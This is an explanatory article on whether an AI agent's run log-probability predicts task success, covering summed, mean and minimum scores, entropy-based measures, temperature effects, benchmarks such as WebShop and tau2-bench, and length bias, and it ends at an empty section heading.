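# Does the log-probability of an AI agent's run predict whether it completes the task?

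## What the log-probability of an agent's run measures

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws the next token according to those probabilities. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it in some environment (a website, a command line, a chat with a customer), and the result goes into the model's context. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until it stops or reaches a limit. One attempt at one task is a run. Every token in the agent's commands had a probability when the model wrote it, so everything the agent wrote during a run has a probability too.

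Developers would like to use the log-probability of a run to guess whether the run succeeded, mainly because obtaining it takes no extra computation. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with sampling several outputs to see whether they agree and with asking the model how confident it is. Both of those require more computation, but the probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. Whether the log-probability is a good predictor of success depends first on what it measures.

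### A run of four steps

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online store in which an agent receives a shopping request and can type search queries or press buttons. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. A run might go as follows, with invented probabilities and, for simplicity, each word or button counted as one token.

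| Step | Action | Token probabilities | Probability of the step | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search: waterproof black blue sneakers | 0.95, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.192 | −1.653 |
| 2 | choose: third product in the results | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.450 | −0.799 |
| 3 | choose: colour "black and blue" | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.760 | −0.274 |
| 4 | choose: buy | 0.95, 0.60 | 0.570 | −0.562 |

After each action, the store returns a page, which is the observation. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. The example leaves out the reasoning that most agents write before each action.

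The step probabilities come from the chain rule, which Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, write for a text of *T* tokens following a prompt as

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid \text{prompt}, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is conditional on everything before it, so the rule doesn't require the tokens to be independent. In the first step, 0.95 is the probability of "search" given the request and the opening page, and 0.40 is the probability of "waterproof" given the request, the page and "search". Products of hundreds of such factors soon become too small to handle, so in practice people add the logarithms of the factors instead. A log-probability is at most zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token or sequence.

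### The agent's share and the environment's share

A run contains text that the agent did not write. Its full probability therefore has two parts. With *o* for observations, *a* for actions and *h* for the history up to the moment of acting, the probability of a run of *T* steps is

$$P(\text{run}) = \underbrace{P(o_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{agent}}.$$

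*mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used this split to compare agents with people on psychological tasks, and scores only the second factor. That is the usual choice, since π is the only part the model produces. Leaving out the environment's factor doesn't change the result in the shoe example, because WebShop's page transitions and search engine are deterministic. Once the opening page is given, that factor is 1, and the whole run has a probability of 0.037, or about one in 27.

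Elsewhere the missing factor makes a great deal of difference. In tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents (Barres and Dong, 2025, *τ²-Bench*), a second language model plays the customer, who can answer the same question in many different ways. Oh and colleagues tried to estimate the missing factor by feeding the customer's messages to the agent's own model and reading off the probabilities it gave them. They compared these with the known output probabilities of the model playing the customer, and the two differed markedly. A separate model instructed to predict the customer came closer to the known probabilities in many cases.

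The score leaves out the environment's probabilities, so an unusual reply from the customer affects it only by changing the history and thereby the probabilities of the agent's later actions. As Cao and colleagues point out, this means the score is not the joint probability of the run. Each action is scored given only what came before it, so the score also differs from the probability of all the actions given all the observations, which would let early actions depend on pages the agent had not yet seen.

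When two agents score the same run, the environment terms are identical and cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses this to compare agents. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model with a version of it after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, on command-line problems from Terminal-Bench. Under the base model, the trained model's individual actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20, not far above the 10.25 for the base model's own actions. Over the trained model's whole successful runs, with reasoning included, the trained model's log-probability exceeded the base model's by about 228, a factor of roughly 10 to the power of 99 in probability. For the base model's successful runs, the gap was 26.

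A log-probability therefore depends on both the run and the model used to compute it. A successful run can be very improbable even under a sensible model, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. For example, fifty steps with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.005.

### Summed, mean and minimum score

There are three common ways to turn the token probabilities of a run into one number.

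The **summed score** adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens the agent wrote, which gives the true sequence log-probability of the agent's part of the run. For the shoe run it is −3.288, the natural logarithm of 0.037. An additional token can never raise the score, so longer runs tend to score lower.

The **mean score**, or length-normalised log-probability, is the summed score divided by the number of tokens. There are eleven tokens here, so the mean score is −0.299. Exponentiating this gives 0.74, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability that the agent bought the right shoes.

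The **minimum score** is the probability of the least likely token or step. The least likely token is "waterproof", at 0.40, and the least likely step is the search, at 0.19. This score is meant to catch a single bad decision that can ruin a run but would be hidden in an average over many routine tokens.

Published papers compute the average in different ways. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, pool all tokens of the run, as above, and also test averaging over the last step only (−0.281 in the example). Oh and colleagues average within each step and then across steps, which gives −0.287. Cao and colleagues divide by the number of decisions, which gives −0.822. The first three averages are nearly the same in a run this short. They may not be close in a run with one step of two thousand tokens and twenty steps of ten tokens, and the choice of average can change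 which of two runs scores higher.

Oh and colleagues show that the scores have a fixed order. When the signs are reversed, so that larger means less likely, the sum over steps is at least as large as the worst step, which is at least as large as any weighted average. In the shoe example, these values are 3.29, 1.65 and 0.82.

### Picking, flagging and forecasting

People put these scores to three uses which are easy to run together.

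The first is picking among several attempts at one task, which is called best-of-N selection. For example, the agent tries the same purchase eight times and the developer keeps the attempt with the highest score. This is a within-task comparison, so the difficulty is the same for all eight attempts and only the order of their scores matters.

Flagging runs for manual review, by contrast, requires comparing runs across tasks. Suppose an agent has attempted each of a thousand tasks once, and someone wants to know which fifty runs to check by hand. A single threshold has to work for both easy and hard tasks, and a score that reflects little more than task difficulty may already be useful.

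The third use is to state a probability of success, for example to decide whether a $400 refund may go out without a human signature. This requires more than ranking the runs correctly, because about 80% of the runs given a probability of 0.8 should succeed.

Each use has its own metric. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Oh and colleagues tested averaged log-probabilities across tasks in tau2-bench, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.65.

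Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The expected calibration error is computed by grouping runs into bins by stated probability, finding the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging these gaps, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower values are better for both.

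A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5, which means it can't tell good runs from bad ones. In tests by Oh and colleagues, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, solved 50.9% of the retail tasks. Forecasting a 0.509 chance of success for every run would have given a calibration error of zero, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. Kimi-K2.5, an open model, solved 96.5% of the telecom tasks, so forecasting 0.965 for every run would have given a Brier score of 0.03. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with different success rates.

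Pass@N is the share of tasks on which at least one of N runs succeeds. It is the upper limit on the success rate of any method for picking one of those runs, because no method can pick a success when all N runs fail. If an agent solves a task in 30% of independent runs, pass@4 is 76%, while a random pick succeeds 30% of the time. Using a score to pick among four runs can therefore raise the success rate from 30% to at most 76%. Pass@N also depends on how many turns the agent may take, so Zhu and colleagues report the number of turns alongside N.

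### Why the score might track success, and why it might not

Oh and colleagues require any measure of an agent's uncertainty to be lower, on average, for runs with a higher reward. There are two main reasons to think log-probability might meet this requirement.

One reason to expect a run's log-probability to predict success is the training data. Most of what people write about fixing software or filling in forms is competent, or at least more competent than random, so a model that imitates it should give competent continuations higher probability. Zenn and Geiping, whose evidence concerns single answers and not agents, call this expectation natural but "too simple". They point to beam search, which looks for the most likely text under the model and often returns worse text as a result.

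The other reason has to do with the spread of probability. Suppose a model draws its actions from its own distribution π and the same π then scores them. The expected log-probability of one decision is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\log \pi(a \mid h) = -H,$$

where *H* is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. (If a different model does the scoring, Cao and colleagues show, a second term comes off for the divergence between the two.) On average, then, the score measures how concentrated the agent's choices were. When the page shows a button that says exactly what the customer asked for, nearly all the probability lands on it. When the agent has lost the thread and nothing on the page fits the request, the probability scatters. Low scores should thus pile up in runs that have gone astray.

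But probability also spreads out when there are many good moves, and you can't tell from the number alone which case you are looking at. Oh and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. In the shoe run, for example, the agent searched for four words. WebShop's search engine ranks products by the words in the query and ignores their order, so all 24 orderings would have produced the same results page. The agent's probability of making that search is the sum over all 24, but the score counts only the one it wrote. Reasoning makes this worse, as Cao and colleagues note, because many different trains of thought can lead to the same action and a run records only one.

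A more basic objection is that the score measures how typical an action is for the model doing the scoring, and typical behaviour can be useless. Cao and colleagues found an extreme case in the N-back task, in which a participant sees a series of letters and says whether each matches the one N places earlier. Their scorer was a small network trained on human choices, not the agent's own model, but the same objection applies to both. Because most letters do not match, a policy of always answering "non-match" had a mean log score of −0.249, well above real people's −0.458, though its accuracy was no better than chance. When GPT-5.6 Luna received a record of its earlier trials, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its score fell from −0.365 to −0.472.

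Finally, the formula doesn't include the outcome of the task. WebShop grades a purchase by the share of requirements it meets, here two attributes, one colour and one price limit, and it hides the list of attributes from the agent. The agent in the example never opened the page with the product details. If the third product in the results were not waterproof, the agent would still have seen the same pages, and the token probabilities and their summed score of −3.288 would not change. But the grade would drop from 1 to 0.75, and the run would count as a failure.

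A run's log-probability could still correlate usefully with task completion. The argument from spread is probably the better of the two, and it is more convincing across tasks, where hard problems produce scattered choices, than among attempts at the same task. Zenn and Geiping's single-answer results also support this. Only measurement can show how large the correlation is for agents.

### The benchmarks

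Much of that measurement takes place on five benchmarks.

- **WebShop** is the simulated store of Yao and colleagues, with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. A run succeeds if the purchase meets every requirement.
- **ALFWorld** turns household chores into text games, as *ALFWorld* (2020) describes. A typical task is to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table, and according to *Multi²* (2026) only completion of the full instruction counts.
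- **BFCL**, from Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, refrains when it should, and keeps track of a changing state over several steps.
- **tau2-bench** covers airline, retail and telecom service, with an agent and a simulated customer who can both use tools. In the airline and retail domains, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, success requires the right final state of the database and that the agent has told the customer what the customer needed to know.
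- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 software problems that, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, come from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to write a working fix.

Results on SWE-bench Verified call for caution. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. The audit found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of these faults and because models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests mark good runs as failures, which would weaken any measured link between log-probability and success. Training exposure would make the link look stronger than it would be on new work, because a memorized fix is likely both to get a high probability and to pass.

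## Computing the score: which tokens to count and which model to ask

To compute a run's score on any of these benchmarks, a developer must decide which tokens to count and which model should supply their probabilities. Researchers make these choices differently, and the choices can change which of two runs scores higher.

### Reasoning, actions, syntax and observations

The transcript of a run contains the agent's reasoning, its actions, the syntax around the actions, and the observations it received. The score excludes the observations, for the reasons given in the previous section. They are easy to include by mistake when scoring a finished transcript, because the scoring model returns a probability for every token, including, for example, three thousand tokens of a source file that the agent only opened.

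Syntax tokens can raise the mean score without any change in the agent's decisions. Most agents write their actions as structured calls, and the model predicts the brackets, quotation marks and field names with near certainty because the format fixes them in advance. If each of the four actions in the shoe example came wrapped in ten such tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the summed score would barely change, from −3.288 to −3.328. But the mean score would rise from −0.299 to −0.065, because there would be 51 tokens instead of 11, and the geometric mean probability would rise from 0.74 to 0.94.

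Some researchers remove part of this padding. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) averages log-probabilities over everything an agent writes except control tokens with a log-probability of exactly zero, such as end-of-text markers. For single answers, *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least likely tenth of the tokens, on the grounds that many high-probability tokens are generic and do little to distinguish strong reasoning from weak.

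Whether to count reasoning matters more, because agents write such different amounts of it. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that with reasoning switched off, tool calls made up 88–98% of the output tokens from Gemma, an open model from Google, and 70–82% of those from Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. With reasoning on, Qwen's share fell to 51–64% in four of the five workloads. A score over all tokens therefore mostly reflects actions for some agents, while for others it reflects reasoning about as much as actions.

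Averaging over reasoning and action tokens together can also hide the signal. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) examined 500 runs of a coding agent, half of them successful. Next-token entropy was high while the agent reasoned and dropped sharply when it began to write the action. Failing runs had higher entropy than successful ones during reasoning but lower entropy inside the action, so the two differences offset each other in a pooled average. The result for actions also goes against the argument from spread in the previous section, which implies that an agent's choices should be more scattered when it has gone wrong.

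The probabilities of action tokens are conditional on the reasoning, which is one reason to be wary of them. If the agent has just written that it will search for waterproof sneakers, the probability of "waterproof" rises from 0.40 to nearly 1. The action score then mainly measures whether the agent does what it just said it would do, and a confidently stated plan can be wrong. Averaging over all the reasoning the agent might have written would remove this dependence, but doing so exactly would take far too much computation.

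In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) count only the tokens of each tool call or message to the user, and leave scores over reasoning to future work. The definition is clear, but given the coding results, it seems safer to score reasoning and actions separately and test each score.

### The shape of the whole distribution

The log-probability of a token uses a single number from the model's distribution over its whole vocabulary. Three other measures use more of it. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token *v* at position *t*, and *V* for the size of the vocabulary. One is the entropy from the previous section, now taken over tokens instead of actions:

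$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose for choosing among answers, is the average over positions of

$$S_t = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big).$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between a uniform distribution and the model's own. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use only the *k* most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_t^{(1)}$ to $p_t^{(k)}$:

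$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}.$$

Because of the minus sign, unlikely tokens raise this "confidence". *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains that when nearly all the probability sits on the top candidate, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore very negative logarithms, so $C_t$ is high. If *k* covered the whole vocabulary, $C_t$ would equal self-certainty plus a constant.

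The table compares the measures for a made-up vocabulary of four words, where the agent in the shoe example writes "waterproof".

| Probability of "waterproof" | Probabilities of the other words | Log-probability | Entropy | Self-certainty | Top-4 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.58, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.92 | 0.77 | 1.28 | 2.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | −0.92 | 1.33 | 0.05 | 1.44 |
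| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 3.46 |

The log-probability is the same in the top two rows, although the model had narrowed the choice to two words in one and had barely narrowed it in the other. The three measures of shape do differ between these rows. In the bottom row, the agent drew a word to which the model had assigned a probability of one in a hundred. All three measures of shape still indicate high confidence, because they don't depend on which token was drawn. Only the log-probability reflects the unlikely draw, which matters for an agent because one such token in a file name or an order number can ruin the run.

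The measures also weight the vocabulary differently. Entropy multiplies each token's log-probability by its probability, so very unlikely tokens contribute almost nothing. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it depends largely on the log-probabilities of thousands of tokens that would make no sense at that position. Top-*k* confidence uses only the *k* most likely tokens, which leaves out most of the unlikely ones. It is also more practical to compute, because an interface may return only a few candidates per position.

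The best evidence that shape helps comes from single answers. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and kept the one with the highest score. On competition mathematics, accuracy kept rising up to 64 answers only when they selected by self-certainty. With the other measures, it levelled off or declined after 16. Selecting by mean log-probability tended to pick responses that contained no answer, often because the model had begun to repeat itself. On the MATH benchmark, self-certainty reached 56.7% with 64 answers, which was better than taking the first usable answer (49.1%) but worse than taking the most common one (63.4%).

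Fu and colleagues kept the vote but used confidence to choose which answers to count. They averaged token confidence over sliding windows of a thousand or more tokens, and scored each answer by its least confident windows or by its last 2,048 tokens, so that long stretches of routine text would not mask low confidence elsewhere. With 512 answers per problem from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a plain vote solved 69.6% of one set of competition problems. Weighting the votes by average confidence barely changed this (69.9%), but counting only the 10% of answers with the most confident endings raised accuracy to 83.9%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 92.9% to 88.9%. Voting is also hard to apply to coding agents, because it requires answers that match exactly and two agents that fix the same bug will rarely write the same code.

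For agents, the gain from shape looks smaller. Bouchard and Chauhan computed an entropy measure from the five most likely tokens and the gap between the top two, and both broadly tracked the length-normalised log-probability. But the runs they scored were greedy, so the agent always wrote the most likely token. That rules out cases like the bottom row of the table, where the measures disagree most, so we don't yet know whether the same holds for agents that sample.

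Choosing a different measure does not make the score safe to optimise either. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write single programs, rewarding it for self-certainty, negative entropy, mean log-probability or the gap between the top two tokens. Accuracy improved at first under some of these rewards, then stalled or fell under all of them. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049.

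### Temperature and truncation

Before drawing a token, most software adjusts the model's distribution. Temperature τ replaces each probability with

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/\tau}},$$

so values below 1 favour the likely tokens even more. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Top-p sampling then discards the least likely tokens and keeps just enough of the others to reach a total probability of *p*. With *p* at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.95 becomes certain and every alternative becomes impossible.

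A score computed after these adjustments depends on the settings as well as the run, and changing the temperature can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose each run has only one uncertain token. In the first run, that token has a probability of 0.45 and the only alternative has 0.55. In the second, it has 0.40 and twelve alternatives have 0.05 each. The first run scores higher at temperature 1, but at 0.5 the two tokens' probabilities become 0.40 and 0.84, so the second run scores higher.

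Sampling settings vary widely across the studies in this section. Kang and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.9. Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for evaluation but trained their agents at temperature 1.0 without truncation. Bouchard and Chauhan used temperature 0 for the runs they scored and 0.7 for extra samples. At temperature 0, every token the agent writes has a probability of 1 after the temperature adjustment, so every run would get a perfect score. Any useful score therefore has to come from the distribution before that adjustment.

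The simplest rule is to compute all log-probabilities at temperature 1 without truncation, whatever sampling settings the agent used. This puts the scores on the same scale, but the agent's settings still affect them. An agent running at a low temperature writes fewer unlikely tokens, so its runs will tend to score higher even if they are no better. Runs that are ranked against each other should therefore come from the same settings.

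### When the interface hides the probabilities

Whether a developer can get the token probabilities depends on the provider, the model and how the agent calls its tools. Bouchard and Chauhan obtained the five most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and for four open models from a hosting company, Together AI. They had to make the agents write their actions as ordinary text because native tool calling, in which the provider returns the model's call as structured data, did not give them comparable token probabilities across models and providers. Most deployed agents use native tool calling, as they point out, so computing the score may require changing the agent.

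That change doesn't necessarily lower the success rate. In the retail tasks of tau2-bench, GPT-4o mini had similar success rates with both kinds of interface, though this is one model in one domain. GPT-4o mini is also from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what log-probabilities newer commercial models provide. A developer has to check what the exact model and mode provide before planning to use the score.

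Alternatively, a second, open model can score the run. The developer gives it the recorded request, observations and agent actions, and reads the probability it assigns to each token without having it generate any text. This technique, called teacher forcing, needs one pass over the text and no new contact with the store or the customer. The scoring model must return probabilities for text it didn't write, which is a stricter requirement than returning them for its own output. *Agent Behavior Maps* uses this technique and covers only open models for that reason.

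If the provider hides the agent's reasoning, the second model has to score each action without it and may assign a low probability to a sensible action. It may also assign a low probability to the punctuation in the agent's calls if their format is unfamiliar. Different models split text into different tokens, so it is better to compare their total scores per action than their mean scores per token.

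The larger issue is that the score now measures how likely the run is under the second model, not under the agent. If the second model is weaker than the agent, it may assign a clever move as low a probability as a mistake.

### Base model, trained model and the ratio between them

The per-action averages from Zhu and colleagues in the previous section (12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own) illustrate how large such differences can be. The paper's text describes these as per-token figures, but its formula sums over the tokens of an action. The formula must be the right reading, because a per-token average of 10.25 would imply a typical probability of one in 28,000, which is hardly possible for text the model itself wrote.

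The paper describes the trained model's actions as locally plausible, and the two distributions overlap a great deal. But a gap of 1.95 makes the average action about seven times less likely, and over twenty actions that would compound to a factor of 10^17.

The figures for whole successful runs, about 228 for the trained agent and 26 for the base agent, are log-likelihood ratios. They include reasoning, which the per-action figures leave out, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Length does not explain why the trained agent's ratio is so much larger. In pairs of runs at the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%, the ratios still differed by 185.9 on Terminal-Bench and by 805.8 on BFCL.

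None of this shows that the ratio predicts success, because the analysis includes only successful runs. Text sampled from a model is, on average, more likely under that model than under any other, so the trained agent's failed runs would probably have large positive ratios too.

The base agent's figure of 26 is more suggestive. By the same argument, the ratio should average zero or less over all runs drawn from the base model's distribution. The positive value for successful runs could mean that they resemble the trained agent's behaviour more than failed runs do. But sampling at a temperature of 0.6 makes runs more predictable than those drawn from the base model's full distribution, and that alone could push the ratio above zero. Scoring the failed runs too would show which explanation is right.

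Another result from the same paper suggests why the plausibility of single actions might predict success poorly. Given identical situations, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases in a multi-turn programming task and 42.8% in a grid-navigation game. After a deliberately introduced error, those shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, and an average over all its actions would give little weight to the few that do this.

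There is a theoretical reason to expect the ratio to do better than either probability alone. Reinforcement learning often maximises the reward *R* minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model. In a deterministic environment, the best possible model under that objective satisfies

$$R(\text{run}) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(\text{run})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{run})} + \beta \log Z(\text{task}),$$

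where π* is that best model, π_ref is the reference and *Z* is a constant for each task. The log-ratio is therefore an implicit reward. An action that both models find likely adds almost nothing to it, however generic the action is. The ratio should also rank runs at the same task correctly. It shouldn't be used to compare runs at different tasks, because *Z* changes from task to task. In practice, no training run reaches the optimum, so the ratio is at best an approximation of the reward.

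In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea as a way to pick one of five runs. For the implicit version, they sampled 16 runs per training task and trained a language model so that its log-ratio to a reference model matched the score from the environment. For the explicit version, they used tree search to estimate how well the agent would do from each intermediate state, then trained a model to predict those estimates directly. They trained on WebShop, ALFWorld and a set of simulated science experiments.

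A small Llama model scored 52.7 across nine agent tasks without selection, with the score mostly measuring partial progress. Selecting by the implicit reward raised the score to 54.7, and selecting by the explicit reward raised it to 61.5. The implicit reward did worse than no selection on three of the nine tasks, including the science experiments it was trained on, where the score fell from 48.5 to 35.4. In a separate test on planning puzzles with up to 128 candidates, the implicit reward's picks got worse when there were many candidates.

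It did much better with an agent fine-tuned on the three training tasks. On ALFWorld, it raised the success rate from 71.6% to 94.8%, the same as the explicit reward, and it also did better than no selection on the other two tasks. A log-ratio can therefore work well for the kind of agent whose runs it learned from, but it seems to generalize poorly to other kinds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the two reward models also learned from different data. It also leaves out the plain log-probability, which uses no outcomes.

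Xia and colleagues also removed parts of the explicit model's input. The score was 61.1 without the agent's reasoning, 61.2 without observations, and 58.3 without both. At least for a trained judge, most of the information is in the actions.

*Agent Behavior Maps* applies likelihood to a different problem, predicting how good a model is without running it. Two models produced 500 reference runs (10,388 steps) in ALFWorld, and 100 open models scored every recorded action by teacher forcing. The paper then tries to predict each model's success rate on 50 other ALFWorld tasks from the results of the remaining 99 models.

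Predictions of a model's success rate from its mean log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.20 with the actual rate, compared with 0.63 for predictions from its number of parameters. Subtracting each model's mean leaves a pattern of which actions it found more or less likely than usual. Predicting a model's success from the models with the most similar patterns gave a correlation of 0.88. The pattern also predicted success better than the mean on BFCL (0.69 versus 0.32), but on a set of small browser tasks neither did as well as model size.

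This is evidence against ranking different agents by how confident they are. It doesn't show that the mean score fails to separate one agent's successful runs from its failed ones, because every model scored the same runs and the paper compared models rather than attempts. Using the pattern to make predictions also requires labelled data, namely the other models' known success rates. The equivalent for single runs would be a predictor trained on step-by-step log-probabilities from runs with known outcomes, so unlike the mean score, it would need labelled data.

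## Correcting for length and for generic actions

A run's summed log-probability depends heavily on how much the agent wrote, whichever model supplies the probabilities. The sum equals the mean log-probability per token times the number of tokens, so if two runs have the same mean and one is five times as long, its sum is five times as far below zero. Attempts at the same task can differ far more in length than in mean, since one may stop after ten commands and another may run two hundred. When they do, ranking attempts by their sums is close to ranking them from shortest to longest.

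### Three runs at one task

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix the same bug three times (the numbers are invented). In run A, it gives up and submits almost immediately. In run B, it finds and fixes the bug. Run C starts like run B, with 400 tokens at an average log-probability of −0.06 per token, but then the agent repeats a failing command until it reaches its limit. The repeats add 600 tokens at −0.01 each.

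| | Run A: quits early | Run B: solves the task | Run C: repeats a failing command | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Sum | −20 | −60 | −30 | A |
| Mean | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.03 | C |
| Sum plus 0.01 per token | −18 | −50 | −20 | A |
| Sum plus 0.02 per token | −16 | −40 | −10 | C |
| Sum, only runs of about 1,000 tokens | left out | −60 | −30 | C |
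| Mean, without the repeats | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.06 | B and C tie |

Based on their summed log-probabilities, run A is about 10^17 times as probable as run B. To match run A, run B would need an average log-probability of −0.02 across its thousand tokens, or a probability of about 0.98 per token.

Adjusting for length cannot put run B first. B and C are equally long and C has the higher sum, so C ranks above B under any formula that uses only the sum and the length and favours the higher sum when lengths are equal. The usual corrections have different drawbacks.

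Taking the mean removes the penalty for writing more, but any token more predictable than the run's average now raises the score. This is how the repeats raised run C's score from −0.06 to −0.03. The mean is also noisier for short runs. If token scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, chance alone would typically move the mean of a 200-token run by about 0.02 and that of a 1,000-token run by about 0.01. Among many runs, the one with the highest mean will therefore often be a short run that happened to draw likely tokens.

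An agent's run can be long because its steps contain many tokens or because it has many steps, and a correction can remove the effect of one and leave the other. One score that Bouchard and Chauhan tested multiplies the token probabilities within each step and then averages these products over the steps. This penalises long messages but doesn't penalise a run for having more steps.

A length reward adds a fixed amount γ per token to the sum. If γ is close to the average loss per token, typical runs of all lengths score about the same, but someone has to tune γ. In the example, run A ranks first when γ is below 0.0125, and run C ranks first when γ is above it. Dividing the sum by the length raised to a power between 0 and 1 is a similar compromise between the sum and the mean.

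Loops neither raise nor lower the minimum score, because further repeats of a near-certain command don't change the run's least likely token. But the score tends to be lower for longer runs, which have more chances to include a very unlikely token. If one token in 200 has a probability below 0.05, a 200-token run has about a 37% chance of containing no such tokens, and a 1,000-token run has less than a 1% chance. The least likely token may also be just an unusual choice of word rather than a mistake.

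Comparing only runs of similar length requires no formula, but it leaves fewer candidates. Out of eight attempts, perhaps three will have similar lengths. The developer also has to decide which lengths to keep, and that decision can matter more than the ranking within the group.

### Empty translations

Machine translation researchers encountered the length bias in the 2010s. Their systems used beam search, which builds translations word by word and at each point keeps a fixed number of partial translations, called the beam size, with the highest summed log-probabilities. Larger beams find more probable translations, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported that quality fell when beams became large, mainly because the translations got shorter. Quality fell more when the systems didn't divide the scores by length. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that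 the decline starts at beam sizes of 5 to 10.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the German translation that their model rated most probable for each of 2,169 English sentences. An exact search is feasible because every added word lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so a program can abandon a partial translation once its sum falls below that of the best complete one. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for nearly all of those with more than 40 tokens. Ordinary systems worked because their searches usually missed the most probable output. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.3 for a beam search of width 10 and 2.1 for the exact search.

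The arithmetic is the same as for run A. An empty translation is a single end-of-sentence token. Even if that token has a probability of only one in 20,000, its log-probability is −9.9, which is higher than the −12 of a good forty-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.74.

Stahlberg and Byrne then required each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source, but a large group still came out at 30–50% of the source length. Dividing by length restored normal lengths, but on a subset of the sentences the exact search then reached a BLEU of 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam search that used the plain sum. Fixing each translation to the length of the human one gave the best result, 37.9. The sum was therefore a reasonable guide once the length was right, but in practice nobody knows the right length in advance. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural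 Machine Translation* (2018) found that a tuned reward per word did slightly better than dividing by length and almost removed the harm from wide beams.

*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that changes to the training data and training objective corrected translation models' length bias, bringing the share of empty translations close to zero. The models could then roughly separate good translations from bad ones, but they ranked the top candidates no better than chance. This is a discouraging precedent for best-of-N selection, where a developer often has to choose among several attempts that all look competent.

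More recent language models have the same weakness. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the most probable responses of several models built on LLaMA, an open model from Meta. For one of these models, Alpaca, the most probable response to 46 of 1,000 prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output". LLaMA's most probable response often repeated the prompt. When it was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. LLaMA did worse on open-ended requests because the probability is split among many acceptable responses. Most agent tasks are open-ended in this sense.

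### Ranking code samples by sum and by mean

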